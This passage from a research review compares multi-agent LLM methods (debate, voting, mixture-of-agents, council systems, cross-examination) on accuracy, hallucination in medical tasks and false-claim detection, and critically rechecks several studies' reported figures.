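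A mixture-of-agents system, a layered design like the one Jang and colleagues tested, did better still, at 71.4%. Its prompts stay shorter than debate's because it doesn't accumulate a transcript, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest size tested.

This result deserves weight because the model was larger than in most matched tests and the comparison counted reading time. But with 1,000 questions, debate's lead of 1.3 points is about 0.6 standard errors, and mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points is about 1.3 standard errors. A question-by-question comparison might be more sensitive. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting using the same questions on which they reported scores. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary and voting has one, so those two methods had more chances to score well by luck.

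Another alternative to debate is to let one agent reason for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports that a single agent did better than a group with the same total budget of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports something similar for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that corrected their own answers in isolation, but was no more accurate. One agent with ten times the usual output limit matched debate while using a fraction of the tokens.

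*PACE* audits nine studies of multi-agent systems, including some already described. The systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines, and they averaged lower in eight of the nine studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a system beat a single answer, it did not beat a sampled baseline. These averages include badly chosen designs, so they don't rule out an advantage for the best ones. In his own experiment on MMLU-Pro, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens.

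Most of these studies compare debate with the simplest form of voting, but voting can be improved too. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) sampled 128 answers per question from a small model and divided them into 16 groups. A group kept more of its voting weight if its members agreed, and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions from 40.7% to 42.2% without showing any model another's answer. For the mixed teams in the 23-model experiment, giving stronger members more votes widened voting's lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points.

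### Debating only some questions

If debate corrects some answers and spoils others, it makes sense to use it only where it is likely to help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this on 300 multi-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset. They sampled three answers, then ran a debate between two agents with a moderator. Voting and debate could each generate up to 960 tokens per question, but debate used far more tokens than voting did.

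With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 43.7% and the three-answer vote scored 40.3%. The total hides many changes in both directions:

| How the three votes split | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All three differed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate clearly helped only when all three answers differed. In those cases the vote was right 16% of the time, so debate had few correct answers to overturn. With another small model, Ministral 3 8B, debate again beat voting only when all three answers differed, but by a smaller margin, and it scored lower than voting overall.

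A simple rule is to take the vote if at least two answers agree and to debate if none do. This scored 45.0% with Llama, 1.3 points above always debating, and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.7 points above always voting. Neither gain was statistically significant. A perfect rule, which picked the correct answer whenever either the vote or the debate produced it, would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral.

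The simple rule never sends a question to debate when at least two votes agree, so it misses many of the errors that debate can correct. Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that the vote was unanimous and wrong on 66% of the questions where debate helped, but their table for Llama gives 17 out of 47, or 36%. The 66% matches the share of those questions where at least two votes agreed. They also asked the model to criticise its own unanimous answers, to see which ones it would abandon. It changed all 127, right and wrong alike, so this did not help identify the wrong answers.

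The rule would also be a poor choice for some tasks. On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with the vote and 60.7% with debate, perhaps because each debater had only 192 tokens for its first solution.

Deciding when to stop a debate is also difficult. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a model judge to score how well the agents agree after each round, and a statistical test to end the debate once the scores are conclusive. On MMLU, the judge couldn't tell agreement on a right answer from agreement on a wrong one. Debates ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions and cost 2.1 times as much as fixed five-round debates, with nearly the same accuracy (94.2% and 93.8%).

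## Does critique remove fabricated claims from longer answers?

Comparisons between debate and voting usually grade only the final answer. But a doctor who asks a model about a patient also reads its reasoning, and a group of agents could reach the right diagnosis more often while inventing more of the evidence for it. Jang and colleagues therefore scored the answer and the reasoning separately. Groups of agents often gave better answers than a single agent, but hallucination clearly fell for only one of the four models tested.

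### What changed when agents worked together

Jang and colleagues compared a single agent with the panel, the debate and the layered system described in the first section. Every agent in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with reasoning modes turned off. They tested each combination of model and system on 200 items in each of three tasks.

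In the first task, the model answers a multiple-choice medical exam question from memory. In the second, it receives a patient's discharge notes and answers a question about them. In the third, it compares a discharge summary with a short account of the hospital stay, marks every statement in the summary that the account doesn't support, and gives its reasons.

As in the methods described earlier, the model judge split the reasoning into claims and checked each one. On the exam questions, the hallucination rate counts contradicted and fabricated claims. On the other two tasks, it counts claims that contradict the document and pairs of claims that can't both be true, but not claims about things the document doesn't cover. For example, if a patient's notes didn't cover heart failure and a model wrote that the patient had a history of it, the rate wouldn't change. So all the evidence about fabrication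 comes from the exam questions.

Four models, three kinds of group and three tasks gave 36 comparisons between a group and a single agent. In 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the change in hallucination excluded zero. Hallucination fell in four of those 12, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in the other eight, which were spread over the other three models. In the remaining 24 comparisons, the change was too small to distinguish from no change.

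These are the rates for the two models at the extremes, as percentages of claims:

| Task and model | One agent | Panel | Debate | Layered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 | 32.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Discharge notes, GPT-5.4-mini | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Discharge notes, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

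The choice of model made far more difference than the choice between one agent and several. On the exam questions, Llama hallucinated about twice as often as GPT-5.4-mini, whichever system it ran in.

Groups scored higher than one agent in 23 of the 36 comparisons. About 18 would be expected by chance, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. The best score on each task came from a group. DeepSeek's best group got 89.5% of the exam questions right, compared with 87.5% for one agent, a gain of four questions. The largest of the three gains was on the third task, where GPT-5.4-mini's score for finding unsupported statements rose from 0.415 to 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1.

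Models that answered more questions correctly also hallucinated less, with correlations between task score and hallucination of −0.82 to −0.97 on the three tasks. But when Jang and colleagues compared the four systems using the same model, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. A group that answers better than a single agent may therefore hallucinate more or less than that agent.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) tested councils of four models that evaluated one another's anonymised answers before a chair wrote the final one. The councils made more correct diagnoses, but this doesn't show that their explanations contained fewer invented claims.

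### How firm the result is

If groups had no effect on hallucination, about two of the 36 intervals would still exclude zero by chance. Twelve did, so most of those changes are probably real, though Jang and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons and one or two may be flukes. No model had clear changes in both directions, which is also reassuring.

But the 36 comparisons are not independent, because all three groups share the same single-agent baseline for each model and task. If that baseline run had unusually few errors, all three groups would look worse than they are. Each system also answered each item only once, at a temperature that makes answers vary. The intervals account for much of that variation, since every item has its own sample, but they wouldn't reveal a fault that affected a whole run.

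One such fault may be that the program cut off part of the discharge notes in debates about long ones. It limited each prompt to 8,192 tokens and removed the oldest text first. A single agent would reach this limit less often because it has no other answers to read.

The groups also used more computation, and no control gave a single agent the same number of attempts. This hardly matters for the eight increases, since extra computation should have helped the groups. The four decreases are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4-mini might have done as well by writing several independent drafts and combining them.

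The debate prompt may also have limited what debate could achieve, because it included an instruction to "reconsider your answer in light of these other viewpoints" but none to look for unsupported claims. The result therefore applies to debate as researchers usually run it. Agents explicitly instructed to check each claim might do better.

### Fewer contradicted claims, more fabricated ones

On the exam questions, the panel increased DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's fabricated claims, which no reference supports, from 14.7% to 17.4% of all claims. Contradicted claims, which a reference refutes, fell from 5.6% to 4.9%.

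Supported claims fell from 79.7% to 77.7% of all claims, but rose from about 93.4% to 94.1% of those that could be checked against a reference. A study that left out unverifiable claims would therefore have reported an improvement. The biography scores of Du and colleagues and of Ferreira and colleagues both leave them out, so neither could have detected a decline like this one.

The rise of 2.7 percentage points probably wasn't due to chance, but the fall of 0.7 could easily have been. This assumes the uncertainty was similar to that in a later experiment with the same model and questions, where Jang and colleagues measured changes in contradicted claims to within about 1.2 points and changes in fabricated claims to within about 1.5.

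It isn't clear why the panel added fabricated claims, since its moderator is supposed to discard anything that only one of the three specialists supports. The moderator may have applied this rule to the specialists' conclusions but not to the details supporting them. It is instructed to keep shared "conclusions", and two specialists can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, so the moderator then has to write its own explanation. The specialists' roles may also have encouraged details that are hard to check. One specialist is a pharmacist instructed to focus on doses, routes and drug interactions, and a textbook passage may not cover the exact combination in the case.

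The fabrication rate is an upper bound, so some of the extra claims may also be true but too specialised for the references to confirm.

Results for the other models were more consistent. For GPT-5.4-mini, fabricated claims fell from 11.0% to 9.6% under the panel, and contradicted claims fell from 4.2% to 3.4% under the layered system. For Qwen and Llama, all three kinds of group raised both rates. No kind of group gave any model its lowest rates of both errors, so these results don't favor one design.

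Contradictions within the reasoning followed a similar pattern. On the discharge notes, the layered system cut the share of claims involved in a self-contradiction from 0.7% to 0.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 1.5% to 2.9% for Llama. These percentages cover very few claims, and the judge agreed with the human annotators less often on self-contradiction than on the other errors.

Jang and colleagues measured what the systems asserted but not what they left out, so these rates don't show whether the reasoning lost true information. GPT-5.4-mini's lower rates could come partly from more cautious answers that omit relevant findings.

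### The model that writes the final answer

Adding agents made little difference when Jang and colleagues increased each group from three to seven for GPT-5.4-mini and Llama. On the exam questions, the hallucination rate rose in five of six comparisons, with an average change of +0.5 percentage points. On the discharge notes, it fell in four of six, with an average change of −0.2 points. Only one of the 12 intervals excluded zero. With the layered system on the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 13.6% to 15.1%, close to the 15.3% it had alone.

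Replacing a single agent had a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues kept the text from the first six agents in the layered system and changed only the model behind the seventh, the aggregator, which writes the final answer. These are the results on the exam questions, with GPT-5.4-mini working alone in the last row:

| First six agents | Aggregator | Contradicted claims | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
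| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.3% | 11.2% |
| None | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 11.0% |

With GPT-5.4-mini as the aggregator, the rates fell sharply, but only to about the level GPT-5.4-mini reached by itself. The six earlier agents neither helped nor harmed it by these measures, so asking the stronger model directly would have given similar rates with six fewer calls.

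A weak aggregator can also do well if the answers it combines are good. When Llama combined answers from six GPT-5.4-mini agents, 3.1% of its claims were contradicted, compared with 14.8% when it combined answers from copies of itself. Llama may simply have kept most of what it was given.

Bad drafts can also mislead a better model. When asked to find unsupported statements, Qwen contradicted the source in 9.6% of its claims after reading drafts by other copies of Qwen, but in 32.0% after reading drafts by Llama. GPT-5.4-mini was barely affected, with 12.5% after reading Llama's drafts and 12.3% after reading its own. The instructions may explain part of Qwen's increase, since they tell the aggregator to merge the earlier lists of errors, and an aggregator that doesn't check each entry will repeat any mistakes in those lists.

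### What models do with a list of their errors

Every group in the study depends on a model reading earlier text and improving it. Jang and colleagues tested that step separately with a single agent. When the judge flagged errors in an answer, they asked the same model to answer the item again, with the flagged statements listed in the prompt. For each flagged claim on the exam questions, the prompt also included either the passage that contradicted it or a note that a search had found no support.

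These are the percentages of contradicted and fabricated claims on the exam questions, before and after the list:

| Model | Contradicted, before | Contradicted, after | Fabricated, before | Fabricated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 3.8% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% | 12.6% | 15.8% | 17.0% |

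GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek reduced both kinds of error. Qwen reduced only contradicted claims, and neither of Llama's changes was distinguishable from zero. Two of the four models therefore showed no clear reduction in fabrication, even with a list of unsupported statements in the prompt.

The improvements are probably somewhat overstated. Jang and colleagues asked for a second attempt only when the first contained a flagged error, and kept all other answers unchanged. Because answers vary between attempts, a second attempt at a flawed answer would tend to contain fewer errors even without feedback. A control group of second attempts without feedback would have shown how much of the drop in errors came from this effect. Llama did not improve, even though this effect should have helped it.

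Llama also replaced old errors with new ones. Its first answers on the discharge notes contained 17 pairs of contradictory claims. It removed most of the pairs in its prompts but wrote enough new ones to raise the total to 25.

Models that made better use of the list also did better in groups. Averaged over the common types of error, the list changed hallucination by −2.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, −1.8 for DeepSeek, −0.7 for Qwen and +0.3 for Llama. Working in a group changed it by an average of −1.1, +0.2, +1.3 and +1.7 points for the same models in the same order. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time. The ability to act on criticism is therefore a plausible explanation, but four models are too few to establish it.

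DeepSeek is an exception because it reduced fabricated claims when the prompt pointed them out but fabricated more as part of a panel. A panel has no reliable list of errors, so its agents have to find the errors before they can correct them. Search tools could give critics some of the evidence they need to do this.

### Studies that report reductions

Some other studies report fewer false or unsupported claims when several agents contribute. In most procedures agents debate the answer, but in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had them debate the criticism of a text. One agent explains whether a political claim is true, using evidence supplied in the prompt. Two critics list errors in the explanation, read each other's lists and revise them until a fourth agent decides they agree or the debate reaches a fixed limit. A final agent rewrites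 the explanation using both lists. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer each question separately. A fourth model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, sorts their claims into those that all three made, those that two made, those that only one made and those in dispute, then writes a combined answer. The three models never read one another's answers, so this is a single round of comparison, not a debate.

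*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) used a graph attention network, a type of neural network, to combine several models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

| Study | Measure | Baseline | Result with several agents | Equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Errors that people found in 20 explanations | 25 (single answer), 32 (self-correction) | 17 | No, more calls than a single answer |
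| Wu and colleagues | Unsupported claims on 1,200 HaluEval items | 16.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 10.7% | No, about 4.2 times the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *Learning to Trust the Crowd* | Questions on which the system chose a false but plausible option | 33.7% (best single model), 36.4% (majority vote) | 26.1% | No, several models against one |

The three measures are too different to compare, and none counts fabricated claims separately from other errors. Kim and colleagues defined error types that would make a separate count possible, but their main result adds all the types together. In their example, the evidence credits a list of political jokes to Fritz Edmunds. An explanation that credits Elon Musk instead introduces someone the evidence never mentions, while one that confuses Edmunds with the comedian Jeff Foxworthy misuses a name from the evidence.

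That result also rests on very few explanations. People judged six of the 20 explanations from the debate fully faithful, compared with four each for single answers and self-correction. The drop from 25 errors to 17 could come from two or three unusually bad explanations. Still, self-correction increased the number of errors and debate reduced it, even though both methods revise a first draft. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to more precise feedback, which fits the improvement that Jang and colleagues saw when they gave capable models a list of errors.

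The automatic scores in the same study barely matched people's judgements. GPT-4 Turbo rated the explanations for faithfulness on a scale up to 5, and every method averaged at least 4.7, although people found errors in 70% to 95% of the explanations. Debate scored highest under two of four sets of grading instructions. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and people's judgements was at most 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

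### Where Council Mode's gain comes from

Wu and colleagues used a much larger sample and current models. Their main test, HaluEval, covers question answering, summaries and dialogue. They report a 35.9% reduction in hallucination relative to the best single model, which is a drop of six percentage points, from 16.7% to 10.7%. With 1,200 items, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

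Several simpler systems account for part of it:

| System | Hallucination rate on HaluEval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 16.7% |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Majority vote of the three different models | 14.2% |
| Two different models and a combined answer | 12.8% |
| One model with web search | 12.1% |
| Full council without search | 10.7% |
| Full council with search | 8.9% |

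Voting alone produced 2.5 of the six points. The remaining 3.5 came from having another model compare the claims and write a combined answer, which requires one more call. Comparing the combined answer with voting gives better evidence that reading and combining answers helps than comparing it with a single model, because voting and combining start from the same three models.

Using different models also seems to help, but the comparison somewhat favors the council because the three identical copies were of GPT-5.4, which hallucinated more than Claude when each worked alone. Using three copies of GPT-5.4 lowered its hallucination rate by 18%. If three copies of Claude achieved the same proportional reduction, their rate would be about 13.6%, and the council's lead would shrink from six percentage points to about three. Web search lowered a single model's rate by 4.6 points, three quarters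 of the council's reduction, at little extra cost.

The combined answers could also introduce or preserve errors. Wu and colleagues found that in 6.8% of 500 answers for which at least one of the three models had been correct, the combining model adopted a hallucinated claim that only one model had made. The panel tested by Jang and colleagues is meant to discard claims made by only one model. Council Mode keeps them to avoid losing correct information, which somewhat weakens its protection against fabrication.

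Another concern is that GPT-5.4 graded the claims and was also one of the three models in the council. If it detects its own mistakes less often than other models', it could favour answers that contain its claims. Any such bias can't have been overwhelming, because GPT-5.4 rated its own answers as less reliable than Claude's. Wu and colleagues also credit the best single-model quality score on another test, 81.5%, to Claude in one table and to GPT-5.4 in another.

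Wu develops and maintains Vectaix AI, the open-source software that includes Council Mode, and the paper declares this as a potential conflict of interest. The public archive contains the code and summary results but not the individual answers, so other researchers can't check how the judge labelled them. They can run the system again, and an independent test would tell us more than any reanalysis of the published averages.

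### Choosing to admit uncertainty

The TruthfulQA result may come more from avoiding false claims than from correcting them. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* counted only questions with at least one false but plausible option and at least one that admits uncertainty, such as "I don't know". When the models disagreed, the trained network often favoured the uncertain option. Giving fewer false answers is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the system knew the right answer more often.

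A simple majority vote chose the false option on 36.4% of these questions, compared with 33.7% for the best single model. If most of the models have learned the same misconception, a vote selects it, but a method that treats any disagreement as a reason for doubt can decline to answer.

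## Can cross-examination tell a false claim from a true one?

Disagreement is a useful reason to doubt a claim only if it occurs more often on false claims than on true ones. A detector can accept a false claim or reject a true one, so a test has to measure both errors. Cohen and colleagues measured both for cross-examination, in which an examiner questions an examinee about its claim.

### The original experiment

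The team drew 1,000 questions from each of four sets. LAMA consists of factual statements for the model to complete ("Bailey Peninsula is located in ..."), and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains questions from real users, and PopQA has many questions about little-known people and works. The examinee answered from memory and phrased each answer as a claim. A program labelled a claim true if it contained the reference answer, and the team checked the rest by hand. When ChatGPT was the examinee, 19% of its claims were false on LAMA, 23% on TriviaQA, 47% on NQ and 54% on PopQA.

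The examiner has no reference to consult, so it looks for contradictions in the examinee's replies. When it tested the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage, the examinee named Hymenaeus instead but also confirmed that Hera is the goddess of marriage. The examiner ruled the claim incorrect because Hymenaeus is the god and Hera is the goddess, though a human checker might have accepted the claim.

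Cohen and colleagues compared cross-examination with two simpler methods. The first is to ask the model "Are you sure?" after it makes a claim. The second is to tell it in advance to answer "I don't know" if it is unsure, which counts as a rejection. In the table, ChatGPT is both examiner and examinee. Each cell gives precision, the percentage of rejected claims that were false, followed by recall, the percentage of false claims that were rejected.

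| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 82.3 / 25.2 | 79.9 / 17.9 | 85.2 / 29.1 | 78.4 / 35.7 |
| "I don't know" | 49.1 / 52.4 | 48.7 / 66.5 | 62.5 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 61.1 |
| One cross-examination | 85.1 / 70.7 | 82.8 / 71.6 | 74.5 / 74.9 | 83.6 / 77.1 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 86.6 / 75.8 | 84.5 / 80.8 | 82.3 / 76.1 | 87.0 / 84.0 |

When asked "Are you sure?", ChatGPT rarely expressed doubt, so this check missed most of its errors. A single cross-examination caught at least 70% of them on every dataset, usually with equal or better precision.

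The paper combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which ignores how many true claims a detector correctly accepts. A program that rejected every claim would therefore score well when most claims are false. On PopQA it would score 70.5, higher than either of the simpler methods. Cross-examination scored 80.2 with one examination and 85.4 with three. But when ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a small open model whose PopQA claims were false 75% of the time, the majority of three scored 82.5, lower than the 85.8 for rejecting every claim.

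Cross-examination also takes much more computation than the simpler methods. If every examination were as long as the one about Hera, the majority version would take about 30 model calls per claim. Cohen and colleagues didn't test how well a similar number of independent answers could detect false claims.

### How much do follow-up questions help?

To measure the value of follow-up questions, Cohen and colleagues removed them and let the examiner rule after its first set of questions. They report a large drop in performance for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which again played both parts. These are the F1 scores:

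| Version | LAMA | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without follow-ups | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One full examination | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority of three full examinations | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

The drop quoted in the text, from 78.0 to 68.3 on NQ, is measured from the majority vote of three examinations. The paper doesn't specify whether the version without follow-ups also took a majority. If it used one examination, it should be compared with the middle row, where the difference is 0.2 points on NQ and at most 3.9 on any set. In that comparison, recall was slightly higher without follow-ups on three of the four sets. Most of the apparent benefit of follow-ups would then come from repeating the examination and voting.

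About 15% of ChatGPT's examinations of its own claims ended without a clear ruling, and Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections. The precision and recall figures imply that, with one examination per claim, the examiner rejected about 33% of claims on average across the four sets. If the 15% and 33% describe the same examinations, nearly half of the rejections came from examinations without a clear ruling.

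### When the examiner is wrong

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, half with the right verdict and half with the wrong one. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions falsely.

In one example, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it gave the shape eight faces, 12 edges and eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each vertex. Eight vertices with three edges each do make 12 edges, since every edge has two ends, so those answers fit together, and the examiner accepted the claim. They don't fit Euler's formula, though, which applies to any such solid:

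vertices − edges + faces = 2

The examinee's numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. An examiner that applied the formula could have found the error without any outside source.

A contradiction can also count against a true claim. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. Asked which club he joined that year, it named Sporting CP, the club he was leaving, and added that official documents confirmed the transfer. The examiner can detect the conflict, but it needs some knowledge of its own to decide which statement is wrong, and asking for proof doesn't help much if the examinee can invent it.

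Some apparent mistakes by the examiner come from the labels. ChatGPT claimed that the "Irish songwriter" Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". The program marked this as true because it contains the expected name. ChatGPT later described Findon as British and named two co-writers, and the examiner rejected the claim because he was only one of the writers. The rejection counts as a false alarm, although the examiner had found a real inaccuracy.

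In a further test, the team told the models to give wrong answers deliberately. When the verdict was decided by a majority of three examinations, ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of these claims, compared with 76% to 84% of its ordinary errors. Some of the deliberate errors were absurd, such as placing the French town of Fontenay in Antarctica. A model told to answer wrongly may also be able to give the right answer when questioned, whereas it will probably repeat a falsehood it has learned.

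### Few false claims, many false alarms

A detector's precision depends on what share of the claims it checks are false. Of 1,000 ChatGPT claims on PopQA, about 544 would be false, and the majority vote of three would reject 457 of them. Its precision was 87%, so it would also reject about 68 of the 456 true claims, or 15%.

Suppose the same examiner checks 1,000 claims of which only 50 are false. If it still catches 84% of false claims and rejects 15% of true ones, the result is:

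| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| True claims | 143 | 807 | 950 |
| All claims | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Precision falls to 42/185, or 23%. More than three quarters of the rejected claims are true, even though the examiner is no worse at its job. In general, if f is the share of claims that are false, R the recall and a the share of true claims rejected, then

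precision = fR / (fR + (1 − f)a)

Whether this matters depends on what happens to the rejected claims. Deleting them would remove 15% of the true claims. Looking them up would mean checking 185 claims instead of 1,000 and would still find 42 of the 50 errors. About 1% of the accepted claims are false, compared with 5% of all the claims.

The assumption that recall and false alarms stay the same is a strong one. By the same calculation, the examiner rejected about 14% of true claims on NQ but only 4% on TriviaQA and 3% on LAMA, where ChatGPT knew more of the answers. With the recall and false-alarm rate from LAMA, its precision would be about 59% on a set with 5% false claims. So 23% is probably too low for easy questions. It could be too high for a stronger model, if the few errors that model still makes are ones it repeats consistently.

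Giving the examinee better information also reduces false alarms. When GPT-3 could read three Wikipedia passages before answering NQ questions, the share of its claims that were true rose from 50% to 66%. Judging by the figures, the examiner rejected about 5.5% of true claims with the passages, down from 20% without them, and caught almost the same share of false claims as before.

### A panel that judges evidence

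Cross-examination tests what a model remembers, whereas a judge of faithfulness only has to decide whether the evidence in the prompt supports the claim. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave this second task to a panel of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat. A sceptic looks for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checks details such as names and quantities.

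Each of the three agents gives a verdict, reads the others' arguments and may then revise its verdict, so the panel takes six calls. A fixed program follows the majority of the final verdicts. If there is no majority, the sceptic can veto the claim; otherwise the panel abstains, which counts as an error. Ji ran each item six times, once for each possible speaking order.

The six test sets contained 1,950 items, half of them supported by the evidence. VitaminC and WiCE use claims from Wikipedia, SciFact uses scientific claims, and RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. HaluEval tests question answering. Each item in the Composed set joins four WiCE claims and counts as supported only if all four are.

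| Test | Single agent | Panel | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +4.5 to +12.4 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 |

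The gain on Composed is statistically clear but has little practical value. Random guessing would score 50% on a balanced set, and the panel identified only 3.8% of the supported items as supported.

None of these differences measures the effect of debate, because the single agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. Replacing GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model raised the single agent's VitaminC score to 90.9%, turning the panel's largest gain into a loss. The paper reports that the RAGTruth difference also changed sign, from +2.0 to −2.3, while the WiCE difference stayed negative. But the panel scores in the table above would imply gains of 3.4 points on RAGTruth and 7.5 on WiCE. Only the VitaminC reversal holds on both calculations.

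Ji also counted how often a label that changed between the single agent and the panel ended up correct. The share was 54.3% on RAGTruth, 50.2% on Composed and 29.6% on WiCE. These figures compare two systems, unlike the corrective flips described earlier, which compare one agent before and after discussion. The counts are also hard to interpret because the paper lists 3,792 changed labels on RAGTruth, but 500 items in six speaking orders give only 3,000 panel verdicts. The total may include the labels of individual agents.

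### What the second round added

The evidence from inside the panel is more informative because every agent there used the same model. Ji used text embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, to measure how far each second-round argument was from the first-round arguments. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means nothing new, and 95% of the distances were below about 0.35. Most agents mainly repeated points from the first round. This measure could miss a short but decisive correction, such as a changed date in an otherwise identical argument.

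Arguments with more new content were slightly less likely to be right. Ji suggests that agents may add material mainly on difficult items, so this doesn't show that new arguments cause mistakes.

The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. After the second round, its correlation with correctness was only 0.10, compared with 0.69 for its correlation with the same agent's first-round confidence. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence 60.6% of the time, up from 53.5% in the first round (chance is 50%). Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, so a user would gain nothing by trusting only the most confident verdicts.

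Ji concludes that debate mostly shifts the threshold at which the panel calls a claim supported. On VitaminC, for example, the panel accepted 76.4% of supported claims and the single agent accepted 58.4%, but the two scored almost the same on unsupported claims. On RAGTruth, the panel rejected more claims of both kinds. These patterns fit a threshold shift, but switching from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5 Chat could produce them without any debate.

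One experiment with the same model, however, suggests that reading earlier arguments can help. On WiCE, agents that could read the arguments from the previous round scored 83.6%, and agents that couldn't scored 78.8%. This is the study's most direct evidence of a benefit, though the paper gives no margin of error for the 4.8-point gap.

The speaking order also affected the results. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, a larger difference than the one between the panel and the single agent. Panels tended to reject claims when the sceptic spoke first and to accept them when the advocate did.

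Ji then had a program rewrite the agents' instructions. On 120 new items, the best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing seven alternatives. It fixed seven items and spoiled none. The original panel had abstained on all seven, and the new instructions made it answer. Another 49 items stayed wrong under every set of instructions, which fits Ji's finding that the agents' errors were correlated. The low starting score is puzzling because the items came equally from the six test sets, on which the same panel had averaged about 74%.

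### Other detectors that use debate

*Towards Detecting LLMs Hallucination via Markov Chain-based Multi-agent Debate Framework* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate in which only the latest verdict determines which agent speaks next, hence "Markov chain" in the title. An initial agent judges a claim against evidence from a search or a supplied document. If it finds the claim true, a sceptical agent speaks next, followed by a trusting one. If it finds the claim false, the trusting agent speaks first and tries to strengthen that judgement. A leader then weighs both views. The process repeats until all three agents agree or it reaches a limit.

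They compared this procedure with FacTool, an earlier system that extracts claims, finds evidence and checks each claim with a simple prompt. The reported accuracy and recall figures give these counts on three parts of HaluEval:

| Task | False items caught, debate | False items caught, FacTool | True items rejected, debate | True items rejected, FacTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 44 of 75 | 36 of 75 | 13 of 75 | 10 of 75 |
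| Dialogue | 70 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 26 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Summaries | 19 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

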